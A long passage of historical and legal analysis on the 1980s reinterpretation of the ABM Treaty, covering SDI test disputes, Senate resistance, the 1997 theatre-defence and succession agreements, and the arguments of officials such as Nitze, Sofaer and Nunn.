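If the sensor becomes good enough to replace the radar, it counts as a component, and the traditional reading bans testing it because it flies. The broad reading allows testing it but not deploying it. Engineers working under the traditional reading therefore had to limit the performance of some devices. Holmes and Weinrod complained that a particle-beam device for telling warheads from decoys would have to run at low power, and that nobody could test space-based sensors and weapons together as a complete system.

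The broad reading also made compliance harder for the other side to check. Under the traditional reading, an analyst had to judge whether a device could do the work of an ABM component and whether it was fixed on land. Under the broad reading, the analyst also had to judge whether the device worked on "other physical principles", a phrase the treaty did not define, and a satellite photograph might not show whether it did.

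Even the Americans who had negotiated the treaty were unsure where that line lay. In their 1987 conversation, Nitze told Rhinelander that he and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had drawn up a list of technologies based on other physical principles. It included lasers, particle beams and kinetic energy weapons, which destroy a target by hitting it. Rhinelander agreed that kinetic energy could properly count. Under the traditional reading, Article V banned a rocket in orbit whether or not kinetic energy counted, but under the broad reading his answer might decide whether the United States could test one.

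The administration wanted Moscow to accept its position. The objectives in the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council* included protecting an American right to test complete space-based systems that used other physical principles. Most agencies wanted at least an "indication of" Soviet acceptance, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to delete those two words and seek acceptance itself.

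### The Pentagon's argument for a rocket in space

The broad reading offered the least help for the weapons SDI could hope to deploy soonest, space-based rockets that would home in on Soviet missiles and destroy them by collision. Yet Nitze wrote in March 1987 that whenever he asked why the Pentagon wanted to put the broad reading into effect, he was told that it wanted to add such a rocket to a planned orbital experiment and fire it at a target launched from the ground.

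The difficulty was that Articles V and VI seemed to cover every possibility. If the rocket was an ABM interceptor missile, Article II listed it and Article V banned testing it in space. If it was some other kind of missile, Article VI banned giving it the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing it in an ABM mode.

Pentagon lawyers tried to get around this by calling the rocket a hybrid. They argued that it was an interceptor but found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar, so it was based on other physical principles and came under Agreed Statement D. Holmes and Weinrod supported the same conclusion on broader grounds. They argued that a precise, non-nuclear rocket that destroyed its target by impact was fundamentally different from the interceptors of the late 1960s, which carried nuclear warheads and relied on radar, even if some simpler impact devices had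 existed in 1972.

Nitze thought infrared guidance was a reasonable candidate for a new principle, but he listed several problems. The United States had studied a space-based interceptor of this kind, known as BAMBI, in the early 1960s. It also had an infrared-guided interceptor programme when the treaty was signed in 1972, and nobody claimed then that the guidance system put it outside the treaty. Nor did anyone make that claim for the ground-launched infrared interceptors that SDI was developing in 1987. Defense Department witnesses had testified that the United States could deploy the ground-launched version at Grand Forks without amending the treaty, but that would have been wrong if infrared guidance made a rocket exotic.

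If the hybrid argument succeeded, the rocket would no longer be an ABM interceptor missile under Article II, but Nitze could not see why Article VI would not then apply. The Pentagon answered that Article VI had been meant to stop the conversion of anti-aircraft missiles, but the article's wording covers all missiles other than ABM interceptors. The launcher also needed an exemption, and the Pentagon argued that it qualified because it carried an advanced sensor to aim the rocket. Nitze replied that putting the sensor on the launcher was "merely a convenience".

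Because this argument was so weak, some officials proposed a reading that Nitze called broader than the broad one. They argued that if any component of a system used other physical principles, all of its components did, and only Agreed Statement D would apply to them. Nitze was willing to consider that one exotic component might change the character of a whole system, but he found it much harder to see how it could change the character of every other component.

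He tested the idea on Galosh, the Soviet interceptor system around Moscow. Suppose Soviet engineers replaced its final guidance with a device based on other physical principles. He asked whether the United States would then accept a Soviet claim that only Agreed Statement D limited the system. "Common sense would suggest the answer must be no," he wrote. Under the Pentagon's theory, a new guidance device could have exempted ordinary Soviet missiles, launchers and radars from the ban on mobile testing, even though these were the components the 1972 negotiators had understood best.

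## How the reinterpretation was resisted and what it cost

On 11 October 1985, five days after McFarlane's broadcast, Reagan met his senior advisers to decide what to do with the broad reading. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish 1986) cites accounts of a "knock down, drag out meeting" at which Shultz hinted that he might resign. Reagan gave Weinberger a finding that the broad reading was legally justified, but he also gave Shultz an order that SDI would keep to the traditional reading.

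Reagan signed the order the same day. In the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), he wrote that he did not need to restructure SDI "as long as the program receives the support needed" to carry out its plan. The restraint was therefore a policy that depended on Congress providing the money, and he could end it without breaking the treaty as he now understood it. Perle, whose Pentagon office had originated the new reading, called the restraint temporary. According to Irish, the administration indicated in its arms control statement for 1986 that it would use the broad reading at once if Congress did not approve the requested funds.

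No SDI project was due to move beyond research until the early 1990s, so Reagan had no technical reason to decide in 1985. Irish found a plausible political reason in a letter from Weinberger that leaked just before Reagan's first summit with Gorbachev, in Geneva that November. Weinberger urged the president to reject any agreement that held SDI to the traditional reading. Reagan would find it harder to make such an agreement once his own government had called that reading mistaken.

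### What the Senate heard in 1972

An American president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the Senate has approved it. Senators therefore wanted to know which interpretation of the ABM Treaty the Senate had approved in 1972.

On the first day of the 1972 hearings, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was asked about using lasers in space to destroy missiles soon after launch. He replied in writing that the treaty prohibited the "development, testing, or deployment" of space-based ABM systems but did not restrict the development of lasers for fixed, land-based systems. Senator Henry Jackson then told John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, that for mobile systems "you can't do anything". Foster answered that the United States could develop and test future systems that were fixed and land-based. At a later hearing, Jackson and several generals discussed how to verify the limits on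 testing lasers. General Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, said the Joint Chiefs had accepted that work on futuristic systems could continue "as long as they are fixed and land based".

Senator James Buckley, one of the two who voted against the treaty, objected that it would prohibit testing "a laser-type system based in space". As an opponent, he had some reason to exaggerate what the treaty forbade, but his description matched Laird's. Frye wrote in a late 1986 article, *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*, that Jackson voted for the treaty reluctantly and on the same understanding.

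Holmes and Weinrod pointed instead to the letter in which Secretary of State William Rogers submitted the treaty. Rogers wrote that the treaty would not permit a party to deploy a system without interceptors, launchers or radars, but he did not mention testing, so the letter fits either reading. The Nixon administration's formal analysis of the treaty, which also went to the Senate, fits only the traditional reading because it defined an ABM system purely by its function.

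Sofaer handled this record badly. He first told Congress that it gave "fairly consistent support" to the broad reading, but his early studies left out Laird's written answer. He later withdrew the claim, blamed "young lawyers" on his staff and argued that the record was inconsistent. According to the Los Angeles Times, he concluded in the study that Reagan sent to Congress in May 1987 that the Senate had been misled about the treaty's meaning. Nixon saw no inconsistency. In April 1988 he said there was "no question" that his administration had presented the narrow interpretation.

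Reagan's advisers discussed the problem at a White House meeting on 3 February 1987. Shultz said that Laird had described the treaty to the Senate under the narrow interpretation, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987). Weinberger replied that these remarks should not bind the president because Laird "was talking about traditional technologies", but Laird had been answering a question about lasers.

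### The negotiating record and the money

The hearings were mostly public, but the negotiating record Sofaer relied on was secret. When senators asked to see it, the administration refused. Sofaer cited George Washington's refusal to give Congress the negotiating papers of the Jay Treaty, a 1794 agreement with Britain. But Washington had withheld them only from the House of Representatives, which has no role in approving treaties, and had given them to the Senate, as Sofaer himself had described in a book on the Constitution and foreign affairs.

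Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen led the effort to get the record, with help from Richard Lugar and Claiborne Pell. It took many months, but the Senate had the papers by late 1986, and Nunn read them himself.

Meanwhile Weinberger was trying to end the restraint. At the February meeting he described a first layer of defence of rockets in orbit, which he thought the United States might begin deploying in 1993 or 1994. He wanted the next SDI experiment in space, Delta 181, to try to hit a missile. The experiment's designers had changed it to miss in order to comply with the traditional reading.

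Nobody at the meeting rejected the broad reading. Shultz supported adopting it, but only after five or six months of legal work and persuading Congress. According to the note-taker, Reagan asked, "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" Frank Carlucci, his national security adviser, answered that if Congress were surprised, it "could simply cut SDI funding", and Adelman, the arms control director, agreed.

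Reagan's staff had given him a longer list of risks before the meeting. One was a May 1985 statement to the Standing Consultative Commission, in which the American representative explained how the United States applied the treaty to new technologies. The staff thought it could be "very damaging" to the broad reading, since what a party tells its treaty partner counts as later practice. The staff also noted that Reagan had ordered Weinberger in 1985 to report every three months on what the restraint was costing. No report had ever reached Reagan, which weakened the Pentagon's claim that the costs had become too high.

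News of the meeting leaked within days. By the next meeting, a week later, the staff believed the leak had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the programme. They had drafted a timetable to begin the restructuring by 2 May, before the armed services committees wrote the next defence bill. Will Ball, the White House's liaison to Congress, warned that support for SDI rested on "very thin margins", according to *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Shultz reminded Weinberger that existing spending laws might forbid tests that went beyond the traditional reading of the treaty. Later that month, in *National Security Decision Directive 261*, Reagan ordered consultations with Congress and the allies before he made a final decision.

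Nunn had already written to the president that a change of policy would bring "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". The threat was serious because he chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the administration could not easily dismiss a Democrat who was conservative on defence as an opponent of the military. He published three studies, on the Senate hearings, the later practice of the two governments and the negotiating record, and concluded that Sofaer was in "serious error" on all three subjects.

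Nunn then joined Senator Carl Levin in proposing an amendment to the annual defence bill that barred SDI tests that the traditional reading did not allow. Republicans held up the bill with a long filibuster, and Reagan threatened a veto. Congress passed a modified version of the Nunn-Levin amendment in late 1987 and renewed similar language every year for the rest of the decade with much less argument.

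Nunn-Levin left the treaty's meaning unsettled but made the question less important, because it barred the Pentagon from spending money on tests that only the broad reading allowed. The minutes suggest that fear of such a ban had already held Reagan back in February, when none of his advisers was telling him that a test of this kind would violate the treaty. But the legal evidence helped create that political danger, because without Laird's answer and the negotiating record, Nunn would have had a much weaker case to put to other senators.

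### Whether explanations to the Senate bind a president

Once Sofaer could no longer claim that the 1972 hearings supported him, he argued that they did not bind Reagan. His argument, which became known as the Sofaer doctrine, allowed a president to depart from what an earlier administration had told the Senate about a treaty unless that explanation met the tests that Arthur Culvahouse, the White House counsel, stated in a 1988 letter. The explanation had to have been "authoritatively communicated", "clearly intended", and "generally understood and relied upon" by the Senate when it approved the treaty.

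The doctrine addressed a real problem, because if the hearings alone fixed a treaty's meaning, the United States might have to observe a limit that its partner had never accepted. Witnesses at long hearings make mistakes, and a foreign government does not accept an obligation just because an American official describes it to the Senate. In his October 1985 directive, Reagan had dismissed the traditional reading as "initial and unilateral assertions" that the Soviet Union had resisted.

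However, the test of reliance was almost impossible to meet, because senators rarely explain which sentence of testimony decided their vote. For example, Laird's 1972 answer was authoritative and plainly intended, and the remarks of Jackson and Buckley show that both supporters and opponents understood it. Jackson may well have relied on it, but no record could prove that two-thirds of the Senate did.

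Nunn argued that the Senate would have to protect itself by writing every important explanation into its resolution of approval, and that treaties "so laden would sink under their own weight". Frye warned that an administration could deceive senators by telling them whatever they wanted to hear, and a later president could then choose a more convenient meaning. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of American foreign relations law, told a joint hearing of two Senate committees that a president may make a treaty only as the Senate understood it when it consented. He said that where officials had made several consistent statements and senators had generally accepted them, those statements were the Senate's understanding.

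Henkin's rule is easier to apply than Culvahouse's, and it fits a system in which the president and the Senate make treaties together. The Senate and the other country could still understand a treaty differently, but this mattered little in the ABM case because Soviet officials had described the ban on space-based lasers in much the same way as Laird.

The Senate responded in 1988, when it considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, an American-Soviet agreement to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Senators wanted to stop later administrations from reversing the explanations they were hearing. By a large majority, they attached a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate approved it. Interpreters would look for that understanding first in the treaty's text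 and the Senate's resolution, and then in what the executive branch had told the Senate. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need either the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or an act of Congress.

The next day Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, proposed an amendment restoring the administration's tests. The Senate defeated it by 67 votes to 30.

The condition formally governed only the INF Treaty. In debate, both its supporters and its opponents said that the constitutional principle behind it applied to other treaties, including the ABM Treaty. But the executive branch took another five years to change its position on the ABM Treaty.

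### What it cost abroad

On 19 October 1985, Marshal Akhromeyev wrote in Pravda that the reinterpretation was "deliberate deceit". The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media attributes a stall in the Geneva arms talks that month to American insistence on the new reading.

Western European members of NATO also disagreed with the reinterpretation. Their objections worried Washington partly because Britain, West Germany and Italy were taking part in SDI research. In early 1987 Abramowitz, the State Department's intelligence chief, reported in *Likely Reactions of NATO Allies to Official U.S. Adoption* that the allies would oppose the change and see it as "tantamount to a decision to deploy SDI". Their support had depended on a promise that Washington would consult them before deciding on development. Kampelman, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, told Carlucci in a private message,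 *Treaty Interpretation*, that abandoning the policy of restraint would be "a serious blunder".

The dispute also made it harder to reach a compromise at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed halving their strategic forces, and Reagan offered not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. According to Frye, Gorbachev wanted to confine work to the laboratory, while Reagan wanted to allow everything short of deployment. The broad reading supported Reagan's position because it allowed tests in space throughout those ten years. But Gorbachev's demand was stricter than the traditional reading, which let both sides test fixed systems on the ground and lesser devices in space. Even if Reagan had never adopted the broad reading, the two leaders would have had to resolve that difference.

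After Reykjavik the administration could not agree on what to offer. In *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze told Shultz that a START agreement required an understanding with Moscow about which work on new technologies the ABM Treaty permitted. Weinberger did not want to negotiate this at all, saying he had no wish to haggle "over how many watts will be permitted for a laser". At the second February meeting, Shultz would not discuss the State Department's proposal for such limits because he expected a leak. Directive 261 then instructed American negotiators to avoid suggesting that Washington might accept new restrictions on SDI.

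The reinterpretation was a serious obstacle to START, but not the only one, and it is hard to measure how long it delayed the treaty. For nearly four years the Soviet Union refused to conclude START without agreement on the traditional reading. The dispute did not stop the two governments from bargaining over the weapons themselves, and they had reached a basic formula for START by December 1987, according to War on the Rocks. From 1988 the United States had its own condition, the removal of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet Union dropped its condition and gave up the radar at the Wyoming meeting in September 1989. The two governments completed the treaty only in 1991, nearly two years later, so other issues must also have taken time.

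### Whether the restraint tied only American hands

In 1987 Shultz described the traditional reading as "tying our hands while our adversary's hands are not tied at all".

This was a weak legal claim. Soviet officials had endorsed the traditional reading before 1985 and insisted on it afterwards, and even Nitze testified that the Soviet Union had complied with it. If the administration had mainly feared a one-sided limit, it could have asked Moscow to sign a joint statement confirming that the limit applied to both countries, but it never did. The broad reading would also have freed Soviet engineers to develop and test exotic weapons, as Perle confirmed when asked.

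The administration had a better argument about the practical effects. In their paper for the February meeting, Reagan's staff pointed out that the Soviet Union favoured fixed ground-based defences, combined with hardened bunkers for its leaders and forces. The traditional reading let Soviet engineers test complete prototypes of such defences. It restricted the Americans more, because they were more interested in space weapons, which they could not test as complete systems.

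That imbalance existed because American interests had changed since 1972. The Nixon administration had itself proposed the ban on mobile systems, and had protected the fixed lasers it was then studying. Rhinelander argued that in 1972 the Soviet Union was better at producing existing kinds of defence in large numbers, while the United States was better at inventing new ones. He thought it absurd to suppose that Moscow had accepted permanent limits on its own strength while leaving the United States free to develop and test new weapons.

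The restraint limited how SDI could be tested. Reagan's staff reported that all his advisers believed the broad reading would make SDI "cheaper, quicker and more certain". Adelman compared the existing tests to buying a car when every part had been tested but nobody had driven it. However, the physicist Ashton Carter, who studied the test plans under a government contract, concluded that SDI could address all the outstanding technical questions about its feasibility within the traditional reading. Brent Scowcroft wrote in 1988 that the United States would "forfeit very little in technical terms" by complying for another decade. Both judgements concerned research, and deploying a defence would eventually have required full tests in space. But most lawyers thought the weapon closest to deployment, the orbiting rocket, was illegal to test under either reading.

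### From Bush to Clinton

George H. W. Bush had supported the broad reading in his 1988 campaign, but his advisers were divided. Vice President Dan Quayle and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney strongly favoured it. Scowcroft, his national security adviser, had called Reagan's unilateral change "unbefitting the United States" and recommended a return to the traditional reading. After months of review, Bush kept the broad reading. This gave the Pentagon little practical freedom because Congress kept renewing its limit on tests. Moscow also continued to warn that any American test the traditional reading did not allow would give it grounds to leave START.

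The Clinton administration reversed the legal position on 13 July 1993, in a letter to Senator Pell from Thomas Graham, the acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Graham stated that the traditional interpretation "is the correct interpretation" (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). Under that interpretation, the treaty banned developing, testing and deploying all mobile and space-based systems "without regard to the technology utilized". Graham accepted this ban as a legal obligation, whereas Shultz had promised in his compromise only to run SDI as if it were one.

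The administration also withdrew proposals to revise the treaty to allow wider defences, according to *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994), an official fact sheet. It still wanted to build defences against shorter-range missiles, and the treaty did not clearly distinguish those defences from ABM systems. This time it promised to settle the distinction in the Standing Consultative Commission, "not unilaterally".

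## Drawing lines for weapons the text did not foresee

Before 1993 the United States had mostly decided alone whether the treaty covered a new device. The treaty limited a device only if it was an ABM component, could replace one, or took part in a test "in an ABM mode". Many sensors and lasers of the 1980s did not clearly fit any of these terms, so someone had to judge each case. A government that always decided in its own favour could loosen the treaty's limits considerably without adopting the broad reading.

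### How the Pentagon reviewed its own tests

For SDI, the Pentagon largely made these decisions itself, though it consulted other agencies. A Department of Defense directive made its General Counsel responsible for interpreting arms control agreements and gave that office a seat on every compliance review group. The officials who had to ensure compliance also ran weapons programmes. William Perry did both as an under secretary in the Carter administration, and a later directive made the under secretary for acquisition responsible for ensuring compliance.

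The arms control analyst Matthew Bunn (1990), in *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, lists the kinds of work that the Pentagon considered legal:

- research, up to the point of field testing;
- development and field testing of devices that, in the Pentagon's view, were not ABM components;
- development and testing of real ABM weapons that were fixed on land, at agreed test ranges.

Most of the disputes concerned devices that the Pentagon had ruled were not ABM components. The definitions behind these rulings were secret, and American officials did not discuss them with the Soviet Union. SDI's managers wanted impressive demonstrations to keep Congress interested, but a space test was legal only if the equipment could not really do the work of an ABM weapon.

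### Four experiments

Bunn wanted to preserve the treaty, so he was not a neutral judge of SDI. But he set out the Pentagon's reasoning in detail and accepted some of its conclusions.

He had no substantial objection to Delta 181, the experiment that Weinberger had wanted to turn into an attempt to hit a missile. On 8 February 1988 a Delta rocket released 14 objects in space, including mock warheads, decoys and four small rockets. Sensors and radars on the rocket's second stage observed them and tracked a research rocket launched from Hawaii. Engineers needed this information to design the sensors of future interceptors. The test was legal because it involved no interception and none of the equipment could realistically have served in a missile defence.

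The plans for "brilliant pebbles", small interceptors that would orbit the Earth and find their own targets, were harder to judge. In a letter printed in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990), the Secretary of Defense estimated that they would reduce the cost of a first-phase defence from $69 billion to about $55 billion.

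Article V banned testing such weapons in orbit. The Pentagon therefore planned to launch them from the ground at its Kwajalein range in the Pacific, on flights that would rise into space and fall back without entering orbit. Its lawyers accepted that testing a complete prototype would be illegal even on such a flight, so engineers would leave off the main rocket, let the ground-launched booster supply nearly all the speed, and have the pebble steer itself into the target as it fell.

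Bunn agreed that this way of launching was legal, because the United States had taken "space-based" to mean "in orbit" since long before SDI. He objected to the sensors, which would guide the pebble to a strategic missile without help from an ABM radar. They would therefore replace such a radar during an actual interception, even with the main rocket removed. According to official descriptions, the 1978 agreement on testing also required the two sides to hold talks if an interceptor could work without an ABM radar, but the United States refused to hold them.

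The Airborne Optical Adjunct, a programme that cost more than $600 million, put a three-ton infrared telescope on a Boeing 767 to track warheads in flight near Kwajalein. Like any airborne adjunct, it was legal only if it could not replace an ABM radar. In early descriptions, SDI officials wrote that it would find targets at long range, track them, pick out the warheads and "hand over" the results to a radar on the ground. The long-range radar in the old Safeguard system had done essentially the same job.

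After critics questioned whether this was legal, the SDI office told Congress in 1988 that the aircraft could not find and continuously track an uncooperative target. It cited weaknesses in the computers, the aircraft and the telescope, which saw only a small part of the sky at once. A year later the office wrote that the experiment would "validate" long-range detection and accurate tracking, and that engineers were adding the continuous tracking it had lacked.

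Zenith Star, a $2 billion laser experiment planned for the late 1990s, raised the most serious questions. It would have put a laser of at least two megawatts in orbit with a mirror four metres across. Bunn gives its brightness, the power it could concentrate into a narrow cone, as roughly 10¹⁸ watts per steradian. Dividing brightness by the square of the distance gives the strength of the beam at the target, which at 500 kilometres is about 4 million watts per square metre, some 4,000 times as strong as full sunlight. Bunn estimated that the laser could destroy an ordinary missile hundreds of kilometres away.

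In a 1988 memorandum the Pentagon nevertheless called the plan "fully compliant". It gave several reasons, and Bunn disputed most of them.

| The Pentagon's reason | Bunn's objection |
|---|---|
| The target rockets would not fly like strategic missiles, because they would be closer and slower relative to the laser and would accelerate downwards | The 1978 definition depended on the target's own flight path, and turning that path upside down should not make a test legal |
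| The laser was not bright enough to destroy many missiles one after another in the time available | An ABM interceptor has to destroy only one missile, and the laser could do that |
| The laser turned too slowly to follow most missiles | This was a real limitation, but engineers might be able to remove it quickly, and Moscow could not check it |
| The batteries lasted half an hour and then needed a day to recharge | The treaty had no exception for weapons with weak batteries |

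The physicist Ashton Carter said in 1988 that it was "very unclear whether and how" Zenith Star could comply with the treaty. The Pentagon's best argument was that the laser turned too slowly to stay on a passing missile, so it could not replace an interceptor. But the treaty also banned field-testing a rough working model of a space-based weapon, and a laser this powerful would have been hard to describe as anything else. The United States never launched Zenith Star.

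SDI officials often described the same equipment as powerful when promoting it and as limited when defending its legality. Delta 180, the 1986 satellite collision that Reagan defended as legal, is another example. SDI's director compared the target satellite, which fired a rocket during the test, to the upper stage of a Soviet missile, but the legal defence was that the target did not fly like a missile. Both descriptions were partly true. The interceptor moved at about three kilometres per second, when a working weapon would have needed five to ten, and it found the target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector.

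### Scowcroft's question

Bunn preferred to ask, as Brent Scowcroft had proposed in 1988, whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union run the same experiment.

The United States would clearly have objected to a Soviet version of Zenith Star. American officials had worried for years about the 20-kilowatt laser at Sary Shagan, which was legal, and a Soviet Zenith Star would have been a hundred times as powerful and fired at rockets from orbit. The United States would probably have complained about a Soviet Airborne Optical Adjunct too. In the 1970s it had objected to a Soviet air-defence radar operating during ABM tests, even though it did not know what the radar was doing.

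The United States would probably also have objected if the Soviet Union had tested a system like Brilliant Pebbles, since repeated tests would have let the Soviets deploy a space-based defence soon after leaving the treaty. A Soviet test like Delta 181 might have led to questions, but not to a serious charge.

Scowcroft's question is more useful for finding double standards than for finding violations, since a weapons test can fail it and still be legal. In 1983 and 1984 the United States tested a ground-launched interceptor on a booster made from two stages of an old Minuteman missile. The Soviet Union complained that this gave an offensive missile the ability to stop other missiles, which Article VI banned. The Americans answered that the booster was heavily modified and looked different from a working Minuteman. Bunn found this answer fairly persuasive, but he was sure that Washington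 would have accused Moscow of preparing a breakout if the Soviets had used one of their old missiles in the same way.

American officials had condemned the Soviet Union for less serious conduct. They called the dismantled radar parts at Gomel a violation, while clearing every disputed American test. When the text was unclear, Bunn recommended using Scowcroft's question to decide when to seek a joint clarification in the Standing Consultative Commission. Such a clarification would limit both sides, and the Reagan and Bush administrations preferred to remain free to test.

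Many of the American rulings also depended on details that no satellite could see, although the negotiators had built the treaty around objects that satellites could photograph. By 1990 the legality of some American tests depended on a cover, a battery or a computer, and Soviet analysts would have had to rely on Washington's account of them. Unclassified drawings suggested that Zenith Star's telescope had a narrow view mainly because its designers had put "blinkers" around the mirror. A planned warning satellite was supposed to be legal because its first version would have weaker computers and communications.

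### Defences against shorter-range missiles

The next boundary dispute concerned theatre missile defences, which protect troops, allies or a region against shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed these defences because American negotiators in 1972 wanted the option of defending Europe against Soviet tactical missiles. However, Article VI barred both sides from making them able to stop strategic missiles, and the two sides had not agreed on what distinguished a strategic missile from a shorter-range one.

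According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive weapons counted land-based missiles as strategic if their range exceeded 5,500 kilometres. But it also covered submarines carrying the Soviet SS-N-5, which had a range of only 1,400 kilometres, so several American agencies treated any missile with a longer range than that as strategic.

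The Pentagon also used an informal rule called the "Foster box", after John Foster, its head of research in 1972. A test needed closer legal review if the target flew faster than about two kilometres per second or the interception took place above 40 kilometres. The Soviet Union had never agreed to either standard.

By the 1990s both superpowers had retired their older short-range submarine missiles, and China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and the American Patriot system had limited success against them. The United States wanted much better defences, but under the 1,400-kilometre standard, a defence against the Chinese missile would have been an illegal ABM system.

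A higher limit created a different problem, because a missile that flies farther has to fly faster. The SS-N-5 reached about 3.5 kilometres per second, the Chinese missile about 5, and modern strategic missiles at least 7. If an interceptor is designed for a target at 5 kilometres per second, its chance of success falls gradually against faster targets, so a good theatre defence would have some ability to stop strategic missiles.

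When talks began in late 1993, the United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had *demonstrated* that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The other side could observe such a test, and American engineers could keep working on everything else. Russia feared that the United States would build defences that could stop Russian missiles but never test them against targets that fast. It proposed a limit of 3 kilometres per second on the speed of both the target and the interceptor. It also wanted limits on where each side could deploy its systems and how many it could have.

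The interceptor limit would not have affected the US Army's main new system, THAAD, whose interceptors flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second. It would have ruled out the Navy's options for wide-area defence, whose interceptors reached between 4 and 4.8 kilometres per second. The two sides agreed on a framework for slower interceptors in November 1995, but could not agree on faster ones until Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, met in Helsinki in March 1997.

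### The 1997 line and two invented systems

Officials signed the results in New York on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower systems based on land, at sea or in the air. It treats such a system as legal if all its tests stay within three limits:

- the interceptor flies no faster than 3 kilometres per second;
- the target missile flies no faster than 5 kilometres per second;
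- the target missile has a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres.

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster interceptors. It sets the same two limits on targets and bans space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles, along with space-based lasers that could replace them. But it does not say that a faster system is legal if it meets these conditions.

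The difference is clearer with two imaginary systems.

| | Land-based system | Ship-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's top speed | 2.7 km/s | 4.4 km/s |
| Fastest target in tests | 3 km/s | 4.9 km/s |
| Longest range of a target | 1,000 km | 3,000 km |
| Result | Legal, with no further judgment needed | Tests meet the target limits, but the owner must still decide whether the system complies with the treaty |

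Suppose the owner of the land-based system adds a stronger booster and its interceptor reaches 3.2 kilometres per second. Exceeding 3 kilometres per second is not in itself a violation, but the system loses its automatic clearance, and the owner has to judge it in the same way as the ship-based one.

Now suppose both owners fire at a target moving at 5.5 kilometres per second. The owner of the ship-based system would break a direct promise. The owner of the original land-based system would only lose its automatic clearance, and officials would have to apply the 1978 definition to decide whether the test was illegal. Either owner would break the ban on space-based interceptors if it put its interceptors in orbit, however slow the targets were.

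The owner of the ship-based system would have to judge whether its interceptor could stop a strategic missile, even though it had never been tested against one. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, notes that each side would make this judgment for itself. The United States had already decided that the Navy Theater Wide system, a real system of this kind, complied with the treaty.

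The preamble to the statement on faster systems added another standard for officials to interpret, allowing theatre defences that did not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic nuclear force. Arms control advocates complained that this was weaker than Article VI, which barred giving even one interceptor the ability to stop a strategic missile. A hundred interceptors with that ability might violate Article VI without posing a realistic threat to a country with thousands of warheads.

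Under the new agreement, each side could raise concerns in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Clinton administration insisted that this did not give Russia a veto, but some Russian observers thought the two countries had to agree that a faster system was legal before the United States could deploy it.

Russia got more information than it had about SDI. The parties were to give notice of tests and exchange figures on interceptor speeds, missile numbers and radar power. They also declared, in the Helsinki statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), that neither side planned interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea. The Navy's system was reportedly just below 4.5. Either side could change its plans, but some Republicans feared that the United States would deliberately weaken its weapons to avoid an argument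 with Moscow.

The 1997 rules were an improvement for slower systems because officials could answer the legal question with three measurements. For faster systems, which worried Russia most, the rules kept the unilateral rulings of the 1980s and added more openness.

### Which states had inherited the treaty

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and it was unclear who succeeded it under the ABM Treaty. Russia had most of the missile defence facilities, but Ukraine had two early-warning radars, and Latvia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan had one each. The Sary Shagan test range was also in Kazakhstan, and Russia was building a new radar in Belarus. If Russia were the only successor, these sites would be outside its national territory, and the Belarus radar would break the same location rule as the Krasnoyarsk radar.

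The *Memorandum of Understanding* signed on the same day in 1997 named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as joint successors. It treated their territories as one under the treaty, so a radar on the outer edge of the combined territory was legal. They would share the single ABM area around Moscow and the limit of 15 launchers at test ranges. They could keep using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those countries agreed.

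Some American opponents of the treaty argued that no agreement could repair it, because it had ended with the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* described Russia as a new political and legal entity that had lost central Asia, Belarus and Ukraine. On this view, Russia could inherit a Soviet treaty only with the other party's consent, and the United States had never accepted Yeltsin's general claim to inherit all Soviet treaties.

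The two governments' conduct is evidence against this view. They kept meeting in the Standing Consultative Commission, and in May 1995 Clinton and Yeltsin jointly called the treaty a cornerstone of strategic stability. If only consent was missing, Clinton had given it, though it was harder to say whether a president could do so without the Senate.

The Clinton administration first said that the president could conclude the memorandum without a Senate vote. It argued that presidents had always decided which new states inherited old treaties, and that the memorandum left the limits on missile defence unchanged. Many members of Congress answered that the memorandum gave rights and duties to new countries and changed the territory the treaty covered. They also feared that a treaty with four partners would be harder to amend than a treaty with one. These were reasonable grounds for calling the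 change substantial, even though the number of permitted interceptors stayed the same. Senators who supported the treaty could also want a vote, to protect the Senate's role in making treaties.

In May 1997, while considering changes to a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Senate added a requirement, known as Condition 9, that Clinton submit the memorandum for its approval. *1997 Congressional Material* lists Trent Lott, Jesse Helms and Jon Kyl among the condition's supporters.

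Carl Levin, who had co-sponsored the 1987 limit on SDI tests, was among those who opposed the condition, and he explained his objections on the Senate floor (Levin (1997), in *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*). The administration did not have the votes to defeat the condition and accepted it. It had also agreed that March to submit the two statements on theatre defences.

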